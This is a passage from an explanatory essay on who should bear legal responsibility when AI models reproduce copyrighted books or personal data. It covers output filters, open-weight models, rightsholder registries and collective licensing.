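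Deliberate extraction is different because the user can prevent it simply by not doing it. But liability deters users only if someone detects the extraction. If the novelist identifies one extractor in a thousand, even a $30,000 award is an expected penalty of only $30. The developer should therefore still have to take reasonable precautions against extraction, though it can't be expected to stop every determined user. A user who posts the extracted novel online should be liable for that too.

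A deployer that disables a filter should answer for the leaks the filter would have stopped. If the filter would have stopped 90 of 100 leaks, the deployer is responsible for those 90, while the other ten remain mainly the developer's responsibility because they would have happened anyway. The deployer may have had a good reason to disable the filter. For example, a publisher's staff may need to quote its own books, but the publisher should then disable the filter only for those books. The developer should share the blame if it supplied the filter switched off and didn't explain the risk.

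Responsibility for an open-weight model that someone runs privately changes once the model is released. Before release, only the developer can remove duplicates from the training data, test the model on well-known works and reduce what it memorizes. After release, the developer can't make anyone run an output filter, and other people can fine-tune the model to remove its built-in safeguards.

Lee and colleagues think courts could extend the Sony ruling, which protected makers of video recorders, to developers who distribute open models, or could hold that the difficulty of removing a work from a model is no excuse. If courts take the second view, Lee and colleagues expect open models to use only public-domain and openly licensed works, or very cautious training methods, while companies with closed models could keep training on unlicensed works behind guardrails. Henderson and colleagues warn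 that a general ban on unlicensed training could concentrate power in companies that already hold large amounts of licensed or user-contributed data.

Someone who extracts a novel from a model on their own computer and never shares it does little harm. Making the developer pay for every such copy would be excessive, but it is reasonable to require the developer to test for memorization before release and fix serious problems. The duty should be stricter for personal data, because a developer can't recall a home address from every computer that has downloaded the model. A company that uses an open-weight model in a public chatbot should be responsible for filtering the output, since nobody else can.

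Datasets are easier to correct than models. Lee and colleagues point out that a dataset's publisher can search for a work and delete it, which protects future models though it doesn't change existing ones.

### What rightsholders would have to supply

Someone has to supply the reference copies for a filter's index. A developer that trained on the ferry novel may still have its text, but may not know who owns the copyright or may have only a pirated copy. Lee and colleagues expect that, under a notice-based system, some rightsholders would give AI companies large catalogues of works to block, as they already do for Content ID.

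This favours large rightsholders. Suppose there are 20 AI services, and opening an account, proving ownership and uploading files takes two hours for each. The novelist would spend 40 hours protecting one book. A publisher that uploaded 4,000 books at once would spend the same 40 hours, or 36 seconds per book. The illustrator whose fox appears in a single picture book would also spend 40 hours and might still get little protection.

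A copyright owner also can't count on a lawsuit if she hasn't registered her work. In the US, she can claim statutory damages, which fall within a range set by law, only if she registered the work before the infringement began. Lee and colleagues note that publishers usually register books, but many artists and website owners don't register their work until they need to sue. Owners who register too late must prove their losses or the infringer's profits. In one case, a man whose eyewear appeared without permission in an advertisement for The Gap asked for a licence fee of $2.5 million, but the court found that his evidence supported a fee of $50.

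A shared registry would be fairer, because the novelist could upload her book once and every developer and deployer could use the resulting index. The registry would have to check ownership, or anyone could claim her novel or block a work in the public domain. AI companies should pay for it, because they benefit from the models and small creators have little to gain from each extra registration.

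Licensing could also help people who never register anything. The Copyright Office's report considers extended collective licensing, in which an organization can license works for a whole group of creators, including those who haven't joined. The illustrator would get paid without having to upload her fox to every service, although the license wouldn't stop anyone from copying it.

Reference copies make much less sense for personal data. Nobody should have to send their address and medical history to 20 AI companies to keep their models from repeating this information. Developers have to protect it during training instead.
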